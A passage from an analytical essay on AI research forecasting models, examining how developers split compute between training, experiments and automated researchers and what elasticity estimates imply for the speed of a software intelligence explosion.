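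The AI Futures Project updated its forecasts about three months later. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the modellers, moved his median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland made a similar change. Their reasons included a new version of METR's measurements of AI coding ability and results from newer models. Both are more directly relevant to when automation arrives than to how the developer should divide its chips.

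### Kwa's model without a division

Kwa published his own model in February 2026. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. In the notation used so far, software efficiency follows

$$\dot{A} = \left(\frac{H}{1-f}\right)^{a} C^{\zeta} A^{1-\beta}$$

where $H$ is human labour, $f$ is the fraction of research tasks that AI can do, and $C$ is the developer's whole compute stock. People work only on the tasks that AI cannot do. If AI does half the tasks, each remaining one gets twice as much human labour, and if it does 99 per cent, each gets 100 times as much. Kwa assumes that AI is never the bottleneck on a task it can do, so the compute for running it does not appear in the equation.

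The automated fraction rises along an S-shaped curve in $C \times A$, which Kwa treats as the effective compute of the best AI. The same chips therefore count in full towards both research and the best model, which makes no difference if the real shares are constant. If a developer always uses 40 per cent of its chips for training and 20 per cent for experiments, the 20 per cent multiplies the rate of research by a constant, and the 40 per cent shifts the automation curve by a fixed distance. METR chooses the constants to fit an estimate that software efficiency was growing fivefold a year in January 2026 and that AI could then do 25 to 50 per cent of the work. Both figures already reflect how developers were dividing their chips at the time.

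So the model in effect holds the shares fixed, although it doesn't contain them, and it is wrong if they change. Kwa's parameter ranges imply that $\zeta$ is between about 0.52 and 0.88. If a developer doubled the share of its chips that went to experiments, its research would go 43 to 84 per cent faster, but the model would not include this speedup.

On the same ranges, $a$ lies between about 0.1 and 0.35, so going from no automation to 99 per cent would multiply research output by only 1.6 to 5 if staff and compute stayed the same. Kwa's median simulation still reaches 99 per cent automation in 2032, partly because compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and continues to grow afterwards, though more slowly. He notes that growth in compute raises research output more than growth in labour does.

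His results also suggest that a constant division is least plausible if automation is fast. In that case, the combined pool of human and AI coders grows faster than compute, so each coder has much less compute than today and a developer would have a stronger reason to change its division. Compute per coder stays about the same if 99 per cent automation arrives around 2034.

METR's model also differs from the AI Futures Model in using a Cobb-Douglas function for labour and compute. Kwa asked Lifland why his team had not done the same. Lifland answered roughly that Cobb-Douglas would allow infinite progress from infinite compute with a constant workforce, which he found implausible. Kwa replies that the ratio of effective labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold over the period he models, so the choice makes little difference. The example in the table above supports him. With 100 times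 the coding labour, throughput is 2.9 under the AI Futures Model's function and 3.2 under a Cobb-Douglas version with the same penalty on parallel work. Kwa's argument would be much weaker if the true elasticity were around 0.5.

### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden start from the point at which AI has fully automated AI research. They hold experiment compute constant and assume that the amount of AI labour is proportional to software efficiency. Labour is therefore $L = dA$, where $d$ is a constant that includes the compute the AI researchers run on, so research inference is constant as well. With the Cobb-Douglas form of research effort, and $\gamma$ again the weight on experiments, the growth rate of software is proportional to

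$$E^{\lambda\gamma} A^{\lambda(1-\gamma)-\beta}$$

Progress accelerates if $\lambda(1-\gamma)$ is greater than $\beta$, which Davidson and Houlden write as $r = \lambda(1-\gamma)/\beta > 1$. Their estimates of $r$ run from 0.4 to 3.6 with a median of 1.2, and they put the chance of acceleration at about 60 per cent. As with taste in the AI Futures Model, the size of the shares affects the speed but not this condition. That result depends on an elasticity of exactly 1, an assumption they call important.

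The division of compute affects the starting speed. Davidson and Houlden define full automation as AI that can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. This provides 900 times the labour, assuming there are enough chips to run the systems. Their median estimate is that software progress would then be 8 times as fast as in 2020–2024. If the whole speed-up came from labour raised to a constant power, that power would be about 0.31. Halving the compute for AI researchers would then reduce their labour to 450 times the human level and the speed-up from 8 to about 6.5. On these assumptions, even a large error in estimating the compute available to AI researchers changes the speed-up only moderately.

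The main version of the simulation sets aside no compute for training. Software improvements raise the quantity of AI labour immediately, without the compute or time that a new training run would take. In one variant, the developer uses part of its software progress to make training runs shorter as progress speeds up. This variant still supports the broad conclusion that AI progress averaged over a year could easily be more than 3 times as fast as it has been recently, and might be more than 10 times as fast.

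Forethought calls constant compute a conservative assumption because the stock would probably keep growing. This is true of total compute, but it is less clear that assuming fixed shares is conservative. A developer could take chips from experiments or AI researchers for a large training run, which would slow research while the run lasted.

### The case for fixing the shares

Most of these modellers present fixed shares as a convenience. Davidson says his model leaves out the incentives to invest in training runs and research, and uses "hacky assumptions" about how investment changes before and after wake-up. Davidson and Houlden describe their model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

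The AI Futures team gave the fullest explanation, in the comments on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. Kwa asked why the modellers had not assumed that compute goes to its best use, "rather than assuming things about the behavior of AI companies". Team member bhalstead replied that they would have liked more time to look into it, but had expected it to affect the results less than other things. He had also become confused about what "optimal" should mean, because the best plan depends on a deadline, as in the earlier two-quarter example, and a schedule of deadlines seemed unnatural to him. An optimal rule might also add variables to the model's differential equations and make them harder to solve.

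He then sketched another way to define the training share, as an average over the year:

$$\text{training budget} = C \times u \times \min(1, d)$$

Here $C$ is the compute stock, $u$ is the fraction of it in the developer's largest training system, and $d$ is now the length of the main run in years. He assumed one such run a year. If a developer has 1 million chips, puts 30 per cent of them in its training system and runs it for three months, the budget is equivalent to 75,000 chips running all year, or 7.5 per cent of the stock. OpenAI's final runs took about this share in 2024. A constant share of 7.5 per cent could therefore describe a developer that uses 30 per cent of its chips for the main run for three months and none for the rest of the year.

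The formula does not determine $u$ and $d$. Choosing them together with experiment compute looked like "a bit of a mess" to him, because the software that matters for a run is probably the software available when it starts. He also suspected that the model's existing split between coders and experiments would fail a simple test, which is that moving one chip between them should not change the rate of progress.

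Kwa's question implies a strong objection. Developers can see when one use of compute has become more valuable than another, and they have every reason to shift compute toward it. Within a week, OpenAI reassigned most of the compute freed by its August 2026 restrictions. A constant percentage for automated coders also could not describe the half-year in which OpenAI's coding-inference share grew 100-fold.

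The error this causes in the forecasts depends on which share is wrong, and by how much. Suppose a developer with 100 units of compute uses 40 for training, 20 for experiments and 5 for automated coders. If takeoff reaches the point where more coding adds nothing, the AI Futures Model would still keep all 5 units on coding. Moving them to experiments would raise experiment compute by a quarter and throughput by at most 16 per cent, so the expectation of a small effect looks reasonable here.

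Setting the shares in advance looks less reasonable if the model starts with far too few automated coders. With the illustrative weights used earlier, and if AI does nearly all the coding, giving coders 100 times the compute would almost triple throughput, before subtracting the losses from taking compute away from other uses. The training share could matter a lot too. If experiments were the only bottleneck, moving all 40 units of training compute to them would double throughput, but the developer would get no new model in the meantime.

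An optimal rule would respond to all these cases, but it assumes that customers, rivals and release dates do not stop companies from choosing the best use of their chips. A path set in advance is a compromise. Dean's rising share for experiments allows for change, but it follows the calendar and would not speed up if automation came early. Davidson's shares start growing quickly when AI can automate enough of the economy, so they rise sooner in simulations where AI improves sooner, but he still has to decide by hand how fast they grow and where they stop.

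## The best division between automated researchers and experiments

A modeller can also calculate the shares instead of setting them by hand. The division between experiments and automated researchers is the easiest part to calculate, because both uses raise research effort. Suppose the developer has already decided how much compute goes to training and to customers, and has $M$ units left for research. It divides them between experiment compute, $E$, and research inference compute, $K$:

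$$E + K = M$$

### Equal returns from the last chip

If the last chip used for experiments adds more to research effort than the last chip running automated researchers, the developer should move a chip to experiments. Both uses have diminishing returns, so each move makes the next one less worthwhile. The best division is the one at which the last chip adds the same amount in either use:

$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial E} = \frac{\partial R}{\partial K}$$

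Elasticities are easier to work with than single chips. The elasticity of research effort with respect to experiment compute, $\varepsilon_E$, is the percentage by which research effort rises when experiment compute rises by 1 per cent, and $\varepsilon_K$ is the same for research inference. One more chip of experiments adds $\varepsilon_E R/E$ to research effort, and one more chip of research inference adds $\varepsilon_K R/K$. Setting these equal gives

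$$\frac{E}{K} = \frac{\varepsilon_E}{\varepsilon_K}$$

Suppose that 10 per cent more compute for experiments would add 4 per cent to research effort, while 10 per cent more compute for automated researchers would add 1 per cent. The elasticities are 0.4 and 0.1, so the best division of 100 units is 80 for experiments and 20 for automated researchers.

If a developer starts with 50 units of compute for experiments and 50 for automated researchers, adding 5 units to experiments raises research effort by 4 per cent, or 0.8 per cent per unit, compared with 0.2 per cent per unit for automated researchers. The developer could therefore replace one unit of compute for automated researchers with a quarter of a unit for experiments and keep research effort the same. If the elasticities stay constant, moving to the best split, with 80 units for experiments and 20 for automated researchers, raises research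 effort by about 10 per cent. A 70–30 split is only about 1 per cent worse, so the developer doesn't need to find the exact optimum.

Cunningham and colleagues rely on a similar relationship when they measure how fast research effort has grown. They average the growth of staff, experiments and research inference, weighting each by its share of spending. These weights are right if developers already divide their spending optimally, because the shares then reflect the elasticities. The weights matter a lot when one input grows much faster than the others. If experiment compute tripled while research inference grew 100-fold, average weights of 80% on experiments and 20% on inference would imply that the two together had grown about sixfold, while weights of 99% and 1% would imply about threefold.

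More data on how developers divide their compute may become available, since Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation as one of three things the public should be able to track. Such figures could show the relative returns to automated researchers and experiments, but only if they list the two separately and the developer has divided its compute well.

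### The trade-off test

The comments on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* contain a proposal for checking a model's fixed percentages against this condition. Team member bhalstead suggested plotting how much experiment compute the developer would have to gain, in H100-equivalents, to make up for losing one H100-equivalent from its automated coders. Economists call this the marginal rate of technical substitution:

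$$\text{trade-off} = \frac{\partial R/\partial K}{\partial R/\partial E} = \frac{\varepsilon_K}{\varepsilon_E} \times \frac{E}{K}$$

In the example above, the trade-off is 0.25 at the even split and 1 at 80–20. A value below 1 means too many chips are running automated researchers, and a value above 1 means too few are.

The AI Futures Model probably does fail. In the illustrative version used earlier, experiments and coding have equal weight and both start at 1. From that starting point, 10 per cent more experiment compute raises experiment throughput by about 3.25 per cent, and 10 per cent more coding labour raises it by about 2.5 per cent. Research taste multiplies throughput, so it doesn't affect the trade-off. Suppose the developer always uses 20 units of compute for experiments and 5 for automated coders.

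| Stage of automation | Trade-off |
|---|---|
| People do most of the coding, so 10% more compute for automated coders adds only 1% to coding labour | 0.3 |
| AI does all the coding | 3.1 |
| AI does all the coding, with 100 times the coding labour | 2.2 |
| AI does all the coding, with 1,000 times the coding labour | 1.8 |

With these numbers, the fixed percentages give automated coders too much compute at first and too little later. The trade-off then falls slowly as experiments become the bottleneck, and returns to 1 only when coding labour has grown about 2 million-fold. Different weights would change all these figures, but a fixed split would still pass the test only at particular moments.

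### The division under a CES function

The elasticities in the 80–20 example were simply given. A CES function shows where they come from. Let $q = A/c$ be the number of researcher-equivalents that one unit of research inference provides, which rises as software improves. If AI does all the research, labour is $L = qK$ and research effort is

$$R = \left(\gamma E^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma)(qK)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

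The returns to one more unit in each use are

$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial E} = \gamma R^{\frac{1}{\sigma}} E^{-\frac{1}{\sigma}}, \qquad \frac{\partial R}{\partial K} = (1-\gamma)\, q^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} R^{\frac{1}{\sigma}} K^{-\frac{1}{\sigma}}$$

Setting them equal, cancelling $R^{1/\sigma}$ and raising both sides to the power $\sigma$ gives the best division:

$$\frac{K}{E} = \left(\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\right)^{\sigma} q^{\sigma-1}$$

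The exponent $\lambda$, which allows for researchers duplicating one another's work, doesn't appear because it applies to research effort as a whole.

Whitfill and Wu derive the equivalent condition for human staff. In the notation used here, with $w$ for the wage and $r$ for the price of compute, it is

$$\frac{E}{H} = \left(\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} \times \frac{w}{r}\right)^{\sigma}$$

They estimate $\sigma$ from how developers' compute per employee changed as wages rose relative to the price of compute. For an automated researcher, the "wage" is the cost of the $1/q$ units of compute it runs on. Substituting this wage into their equation and converting researchers back into chips gives the same division as before.

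The best division doesn't depend on the price of chips, because a chip costs the same whether it runs experiments or automated researchers. According to the Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*, the analysis firm SemiAnalysis found that the price of renting H100s on a one-year contract rose 60 per cent in a year. That is a reason to buy less compute per human researcher, but not to move chips between experiments and automated researchers.

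Better software has two opposite effects on the division. Each chip provides more research labour, which is a reason to give more chips to automated researchers. But the developer also needs fewer chips for the same amount of labour, so it can use more of them for experiments. If $\gamma$ is 0.5, the best share for automated researchers is 50 per cent when $q$ is 1. When $q$ rises to 4, the best share rises to 80 per cent if $\sigma$ is 2, falls to 33 per cent if $\sigma$ is 0.5, and stays at 50 per cent if $\sigma$ is 1, because the two effects then cancel out.

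### The Cobb-Douglas defence of fixed shares

In the Cobb-Douglas case, where $\sigma$ is 1, $q$ drops out of the formula. The best division then gives experiments a share $\gamma$ of research compute and automated researchers $1-\gamma$, however good the software becomes. At any other value of $\sigma$, the best division changes whenever $q$ does, so no fixed share can be exactly optimal at every level of software.

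This is a better justification than convenience for keeping both shares of compute constant in Forethought's simulation, which is Cobb-Douglas. Its division can be the best one throughout, but only if it matches the weights at the start. If $\gamma$ is 0.8, for example, a constant 50–50 split is always wrong.

Kwa's model for METR offers a possible range for the constant. He assumes that labour accounts for 12 to 35 per cent of the combined exponents on labour and compute. If AI did all the labour and the exponent on compute reflected only experiments, automated researchers should get 12 to 35 per cent of research compute. The model itself can't be used to choose this share, because it includes no benefit from running more AI.

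Kwa also defends the Cobb-Douglas form. He notes that the AI Futures team's plausible range for its substitution parameter includes zero, which is the Cobb-Douglas case. He is not convinced by Lifland's objection about infinite compute, because he thinks a developer with infinite compute could reach superintelligence in days to weeks, and could then develop algorithms in months that would otherwise take humans billions of years.

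For choosing shares, though, the function only has to be about right over the range a developer will pass through. Suppose 80–20 is the best division now and $q$ then rises 100-fold. If $\sigma$ is 0.87, the AI Futures team's median, the best share for automated researchers falls from 20 to about 12 per cent, and a developer that stayed at 20 per cent would lose less than 3 per cent of its research effort. If $\sigma$ is 0.5, the best share falls to about 2 per cent, and a developer that stayed at 20 per cent would lose about 16 per cent of its research effort. Cobb-Douglas is therefore a good enough approximation for this purpose only if $\sigma$ is close to 1, and estimates of $\sigma$ vary widely.

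Human researchers weaken it further. With staff included, labour is $L = H + qK$, and the best amount of research inference in the Cobb-Douglas case becomes

$$K = (1-\gamma)M - \frac{\gamma H}{q}$$

or zero if the right-hand side is negative. Suppose a developer has 100 human researchers, 100 units of research compute and a $\gamma$ of 0.8. If one unit runs the equivalent of 5 researchers, only 4 units should go to automated researchers. If it runs the equivalent of 50, just over 18 should. The share approaches 20 per cent only when AI provides nearly all the labour. Fixed shares are therefore easier to defend in Forethought's simulation, which starts after full automation, than in the AI Futures Model, which includes the years when people and AI systems work together.

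The formula also assumes that better software helps automated researchers but doesn't reduce the compute that experiments need. If it improved both at the same rate, the best division would stay constant for any value of $\sigma$. That could be roughly true of small experiments, which need less compute as methods improve. Whitfill and Wu point out that it isn't true of tests near the size of the best models. Better software raises the effective compute of the test and of the main training run in the same proportion, so the developer can't run more of these tests than before.

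### Where the premises are weakest

The condition assumes that every chip is equally useful for either purpose. Suppose a chip loses 30 per cent of its value when the developer moves it, because the hardware or the data centre suits its original use better. Moving a chip from automated researchers to experiments is then worthwhile only if the trade-off is below 0.7, and moving one the other way is worthwhile only if it is above about 1.4. Any trade-off between those values is consistent with a sensible division, so a model with realistic hardware needn't meet the condition exactly. The developer can narrow the range when it buys new chips by choosing the kind it is short of.

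The formula also assumes that one decision-maker chooses the split. Tadepalli justifies a similar assumption by treating the developer as a profit-maximising company that allocates people and compute internally. But at Google, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the AI compute crunch driving Google researchers to quit* (2026), the search and cloud businesses compete with AI researchers for chips. One researcher, Andrew Dai, left because he didn't think he could get enough compute there to make the Gemini model better at understanding images. The Hindustan Times reports that Noam Shazeer, whom Google had paid $2.7 billion to bring back in 2024, told one of his teams that the company had cut its compute in favour of another project. He left for OpenAI soon afterwards.

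These stories are weaker evidence of bad allocation than they look, because even a developer that divided its chips perfectly would turn down good projects and move compute from some teams to others. Google told the Los Angeles Times that it has a "rigorous, ongoing process" for directing compute to its most important priorities. More worryingly, the same article reports that access to compute affects which leaders researchers at Google DeepMind align themselves with, which suggests that influence, as well as expected results, affects who gets compute. Neither report compares experiments with automated researchers, so they don't show which of the two might be getting too much compute.

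A developer could also choose the right totals for experiments and AI agents and still waste compute if each team had fixed, separate budgets for the two. If one team had a trade-off of 0.25 and another had a trade-off of 4, the first could give the second a chip's worth of agent time in exchange for a chip's worth of experiments. Both would then get more research done without changing the company's overall division of compute. A model with a single $E$ and a single $K$ leaves out this waste.

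The developer must also know the returns to each use, though not the whole production function. Cunningham and colleagues argue that it may be possible to measure how research responds to better AI without fully understanding how AI and people combine, and the same is true of extra compute. In principle, a developer could give some randomly chosen teams 10 per cent more experiment compute and others 10 per cent more agent time, then compare their progress. But useful results can take months to appear, and a discovery by one team soon helps the others. Moderate mistakes do fairly little harm, however. If the true elasticities are 0.4 and 0.1 but the developer believes they are 0.3 and 0.2, it will choose a 60–40 split and lose less than 5 per cent of its research effort.

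A bigger problem is that automation itself may change the returns, so even a true Cobb-Douglas function justifies fixed shares only while the kind of research stays the same. The switch to research that needs less experiment compute, which Lifland raised in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, would lower $\gamma$. If $\gamma$ fell from 0.8 to 0.6 in the Cobb-Douglas case, the best share for automated researchers would rise from 20 to 40 per cent, and a developer that stayed at 20 per cent would get about 10 per cent less research effort than it could with the best split.

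Finally, the condition maximises current research effort. If the division affects the future only through software efficiency, maximising effort at each moment also produces the best software at every later date. But experiments can also produce data that helps train a later model, and automated researchers can build tools that become useful only after months of work. A developer that cares about next year's models should count those benefits too, and may then prefer a division that gives it less research effort today.

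The best division also depends on the size of the main training run if research requires tests near the size of the best models. With $\sigma$ at 0.5, doubling the size of the main run reduces the best ratio of research inference to experiments by about 29 per cent. A developer that started with 80 per cent of its research compute on experiments and 20 per cent on inference should then move to roughly 85 and 15 per cent, even if its total research compute and the quality of its automated researchers stay the same.

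## How far automated researchers can make up for scarce experiments

The best split of compute between experiments and automated researchers depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. Whitfill and Wu were the first to estimate $\sigma$ from AI developers' choices, and got 2.58 from one version of their model and about zero from another. In the earlier example, the best share for automated researchers starts at 20 per cent. If each chip could run 100 times as many of them, that share would rise to over 99 per cent if $\sigma$ is 2.58, or fall to about a quarter of 1 per cent if it is zero.

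### Estimates from developers' choices

Between 2014 and 2024, the price of a calculation fell steeply compared with researchers' wages. Compute per employee should have risen a lot in response if compute can easily replace labour, and not at all if research needs the two in fixed proportions. Taking logarithms of Whitfill and Wu's condition for the cheapest mix gives a straight line with $\sigma$ as its slope:

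$$\ln\frac{E}{H} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{r} + \text{constant}$$

The data cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. Each of the 27 observations is for one company in one year, and each company has its own constant.

In the baseline model, where experiments count as raw compute, $\sigma$ is 2.58 with a standard error of 0.34, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes. The "frontier experiments" model instead divides research compute by training compute to measure how many tests a company could run near the size of its best models. Its estimate of $\sigma$ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow a negative $\sigma$, so Whitfill and Wu read the result as zero, meaning that more labour would achieve nothing without more tests. Their simulations give larger standard errors, 0.66 and 0.42 respectively, but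 the estimates stay on opposite sides of 1 even if each is moved two of these errors towards it.

The same facts can support both answers, depending on whether compute is measured in calculations or in full-size tests. Suppose, for illustration, that the price of a calculation falls to a tenth while wages stay the same, compute per researcher rises 380-fold, and training runs grow 1,000-fold. Calculations are then ten times cheaper and each researcher uses 380 times as many, which gives an elasticity of 2.58. But a full-size test is 100 times more expensive, because it takes 1,000 times as many calculations, and the number of tests per researcher has fallen by 62 per cent, which gives an elasticity of about 0.2.

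The choice between the models therefore depends on whether research needs tests that grow with the main training run. Whitfill and Wu couldn't determine this from their data because they had no yearly figures for research compute. They assumed that it was always a third of training compute, the ratio that The Information reported for OpenAI in 2024. A different constant ratio would give the same slope. But assuming any constant ratio fixes the number of near-frontier tests at the same value for every company in every year, so the regression data contain no variation in that number. The estimate near zero shows only that companies with the same training compute had about the same number of employees, whatever the relative wage. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge in a footnote that this estimate could be "badly wrong".

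A related weakness is that the baseline calculates "research compute per employee" by dividing training compute per employee by three. Training compute per employee would have risen as companies learned that larger models work better, even if prices had never changed, and the regression would attribute some of that rise to cheaper compute.

The wage data are patchy too. Financial statements give staff costs for DeepMind up to 2023 and for OpenAI from 2016 to 2018, and for the rest Whitfill and Wu pieced together salaries from job advertisements, pay websites and news reports. Headcounts include operations and product staff, which does no harm only if their proportion stayed constant. They tried several other samples and methods (standard errors in brackets):

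| Sample or method | $\sigma$, raw compute | $\sigma$, near-frontier tests |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| DeepMind only, 11 observations | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| 2020 onwards, 16 observations | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Local wages used to predict relative prices | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

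DeepMind has the best wage data, and its results are much the same as the full sample's, so errors in the wage data are probably not the main problem. The baseline result is less robust than Whitfill and Wu suggest when they call the results qualitatively similar throughout. With data from 2020 onwards, the baseline estimate of the elasticity of substitution is less than one standard error above 1, and with different compute prices it falls below 1, which would make labour and compute weak complements. A year later, Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, described the findings as inconclusive.

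### The case that compute will be the bottleneck

Sceptics of a software intelligence explosion don't need an exact value for $\sigma$. Their argument has four premises:

1. Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as thought, and experiments take compute.
2. The compute stock stays fixed.
3. Labour and experiment compute are complements, so research effort has a ceiling however many researchers the developer runs.
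4. Ideas get harder to find, so steady progress needs ever more research effort.

If all four are true, progress speeds up until research effort nears its ceiling and then slows down. Progress would avoid this slowdown only if ideas got easier to find as software improved. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because a constant human workforce could then have set off an explosion without AI.

The height of the ceiling comes from the CES function. Its exponent, $\rho$, equals $(\sigma-1)/\sigma$ and is negative for complements. As labour grows without limit, the labour term shrinks to nothing and leaves

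$$R_{\max} = \gamma^{1/\rho}$$

where $\gamma$ is the weight on experiments and research effort starts at 1. With equal weights and an exponent of −0.2, the ceiling is $0.5^{-5}$, or 32. Davidson, who examined the argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), treats research effort as the pace of software progress. On that reading, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could make progress only about 30 times as fast as it is today.

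Epoch AI had made the argument with a lower figure. It cited an elasticity of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing, which is equivalent to an exponent of roughly −0.4. Davidson calculates that this would cap progress at about 6 times today's pace. He had heard that economists' estimates of the exponent range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the cap between about 2 and 100 times today's pace.

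He keeps the weights equal and considers them less important than the exponent, but they affect the ceiling a lot. With an exponent of −0.2, a weight on experiments of 0.6 lowers the ceiling from 32 to 13, and a weight of 0.4 raises it to 98. (In the earlier rough calculation for OpenAI, experiments took about 60 per cent of the research budget.) Duplicated work would reduce the speed-up further. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, the pace of progress rises only with the square root of research effort, so a 32-fold limit on effort allows less than a sixfold speed-up.

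### Davidson's replies

Some of Davidson's replies challenge the numbers borrowed from economics. AI researchers can run a smaller test or stop a failing one early, and a washing-machine factory has no equivalent, so manufacturing may be a poor guide to AI research. Economists' estimates also cover the effect of adding workers, but not of making them cleverer or faster at thinking. Davidson cites a survey by Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if all the field's research staff were as good as the top employee instead of the median one. Their median answer was six times. If that is even roughly right, a ceiling of 6 is too low, because better human researchers alone would reach it.

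He also argues that complementarity weakens with time. Studies that follow an economy for longer tend to find higher elasticities, and the economist Charles Jones has suggested that this is because firms eventually invent ways of working that suit the inputs they have. Fast-thinking AI systems might reorganise research in days or weeks. In principle they could work through a neural network's calculations themselves instead of running the experiment, though Davidson agrees that this would never be practical. The argument is weakest on how AI systems would find the new ways of working. A developer has to do some large training runs to learn which small tests predict their results, and faster thinking does not shorten those runs.

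The reply he considers most important is that only one route to better AI has to be free of the bottleneck, which resembles Lifland's point about switching to research that needs fewer chips. Researchers might extrapolate from small experiments, design much better ones, or improve scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. Having several routes is a good reason to expect a higher elasticity at first, but the gains from a route can run out. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of code that already gets half of what its chips can deliver, so its efficiency can only double. They also consider two necessary processes that each take half the compute. A developer that cut the compute for one to zero would only double its overall efficiency, and would then have to improve the other to gain more.

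Davidson makes a strong historical argument against the frontier-experiments model. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer near-frontier tests. If these tests were the essential input, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it didn't. A defender of the model can answer that larger experiments reveal improvements that small ones cannot, and that this made up for having fewer of them. That answer explains the past, but it implies a worse outlook for progress with a fixed stock of compute, because experiments would stop getting larger. Chan and colleagues raise a similar concern about estimates of research productivity, which all come from years of rapid growth in compute.

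Davidson thinks a maximum speed-up below 10-fold is implausible and one below 30-fold somewhat implausible, so he puts the exponent between −0.2 and 0. He bases this on conversations with AI researchers and on his own list of what unlimited labour could do. This is a reasonable way to form a guess, but because he derives the exponent from the maximum speed-up, the exponent is not independent evidence for that maximum. He accepts that a sceptic could simply believe the maximum is low. He tentatively estimates a 10 to 40 per cent chance that better software alone could raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year, despite compute bottlenecks.

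### From small changes to extreme ones

Davidson notes that studies of other industries often cover only about a twofold variation in the ratio of labour to capital, while an intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. This objection to extrapolating from those studies deserves more attention than he gives it. The table shows research effort for several exponents, with equal weights and fixed experiment compute. The last column shows the share of research compute that should go to automated researchers once they supply 1,000 times the starting labour, if AI does all the research.

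| Exponent ($\sigma$) | 2 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Ceiling | Best share at 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (0.5) | 1.33 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 | 0.1% |
| −0.4 (0.71) | 1.38 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 | 6% |
| −0.2 (0.83) | 1.40 | 10 | 20 | 32 | 20% |
| −0.1 (0.91) | 1.41 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 | 33% |
| 0 (1) | 1.41 | 32 | 316 | none | 50% |

When labour doubles, the output predicted with an exponent of −0.2 differs by about 1 per cent from the output in the Cobb-Douglas case. No study of research output is nearly that precise, so data from a twofold range can't distinguish a 32-fold ceiling from no ceiling. CES may also be the wrong function. Economists use it largely because it is convenient, and even if it fits well over a small range, the true ceiling may be somewhere else or may not exist.

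Davidson concludes that exponents between −0.2 and 0 give similar results until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. In the table, however, 1,000 times the labour already produces only a third as much research effort at −0.2 as at 0, the Cobb-Douglas case. The best share of compute for automated researchers also differs, at 20 per cent for −0.2 and 50 per cent for 0.

Compute per researcher at AI developers has varied much more than the equivalent ratio in manufacturing. It rose for a decade, whereas automation would lower it by making labour plentiful and compute scarce. The first stages of automation would return developers to ratios they have worked with before. That experience is useful only if experiments of the old size can still improve the newest models.

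### The slow corporation

In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt tried to work around the lack of data with a thought experiment, *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*. He compares three imaginary companies with the same total compute, 10 million H100-years.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
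| Their quality | Median at a leading AI company | Typical of a leading company after rapid hiring | Equal to the world's 100 best |
| H100s | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people, so they get 50 years of thinking time in one calendar year. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieved. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so he argues that it should also bring at least a tenfold speed-up, and his best guess is 20-fold. Anyone who thinks SlowCorp would be much slower than NormalCorp but AutomatedCorp only a little faster has to explain what is special about today's amount of labour.

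Complementarity is one such explanation. In a CES function with equal weights and an exponent of −0.2, dividing labour by 250 makes research 33 times slower, while multiplying it by 250 makes research less than 8 times faster. With an exponent of −1, the same changes make research about 125 times slower and about 2 times faster. Someone who believes in strong bottlenecks can therefore agree with Greenblatt about SlowCorp and still expect little from AutomatedCorp.

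Greenblatt anticipates this objection with the example of wheat, where losing most of the water ruins the crop but adding far more hardly helps. He replies that the compute used in AI research has grown by more than seven orders of magnitude since 2012. If labour and compute were strong complements, one of them should have become almost worthless, and neither did. This is good evidence against an exponent of −1 if raw compute is the right measure. A critic objected in the comments that the bottleneck view is about near-frontier experiments, whose number did not grow by seven orders of magnitude.

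Greenblatt answered that AutomatedCorp could aim for a smaller model. It might use 1,000 times less training compute, a reduction he equates to a little over four years of algorithmic progress, so that it could run many tests close to full size. The critic doubted that researchers could have discovered reasoning models or tool use by experimenting on models as small as GPT-2.

Another commenter pointed out that SlowCorp would have 625,000 H100s for each researcher and no established way of using them. It would do badly partly because it would inherit methods designed for a different ratio of labour to compute. AutomatedCorp's researchers would have decades of thinking time to develop new methods, so SlowCorp's poor performance probably overstates the value of extra labour.

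AutomatedCorp uses a fifth of its compute to run its researchers, or about 10 H100s for each of the 200,000 copies. Greenblatt doesn't ask whether a fifth is the right amount. Cutting it to a tenth would halve the number of copies and leave 12.5 per cent more compute for everything else. If all of that went to experiments, the change would help only if research effort were about six times as sensitive to experiment compute as to labour. The thought experiment gives no estimate of that ratio. It is useful for testing whether someone's beliefs about the effects of more and less labour are consistent, but the 20-fold figure is a guess about a hypothetical company.

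### What AI researchers expected

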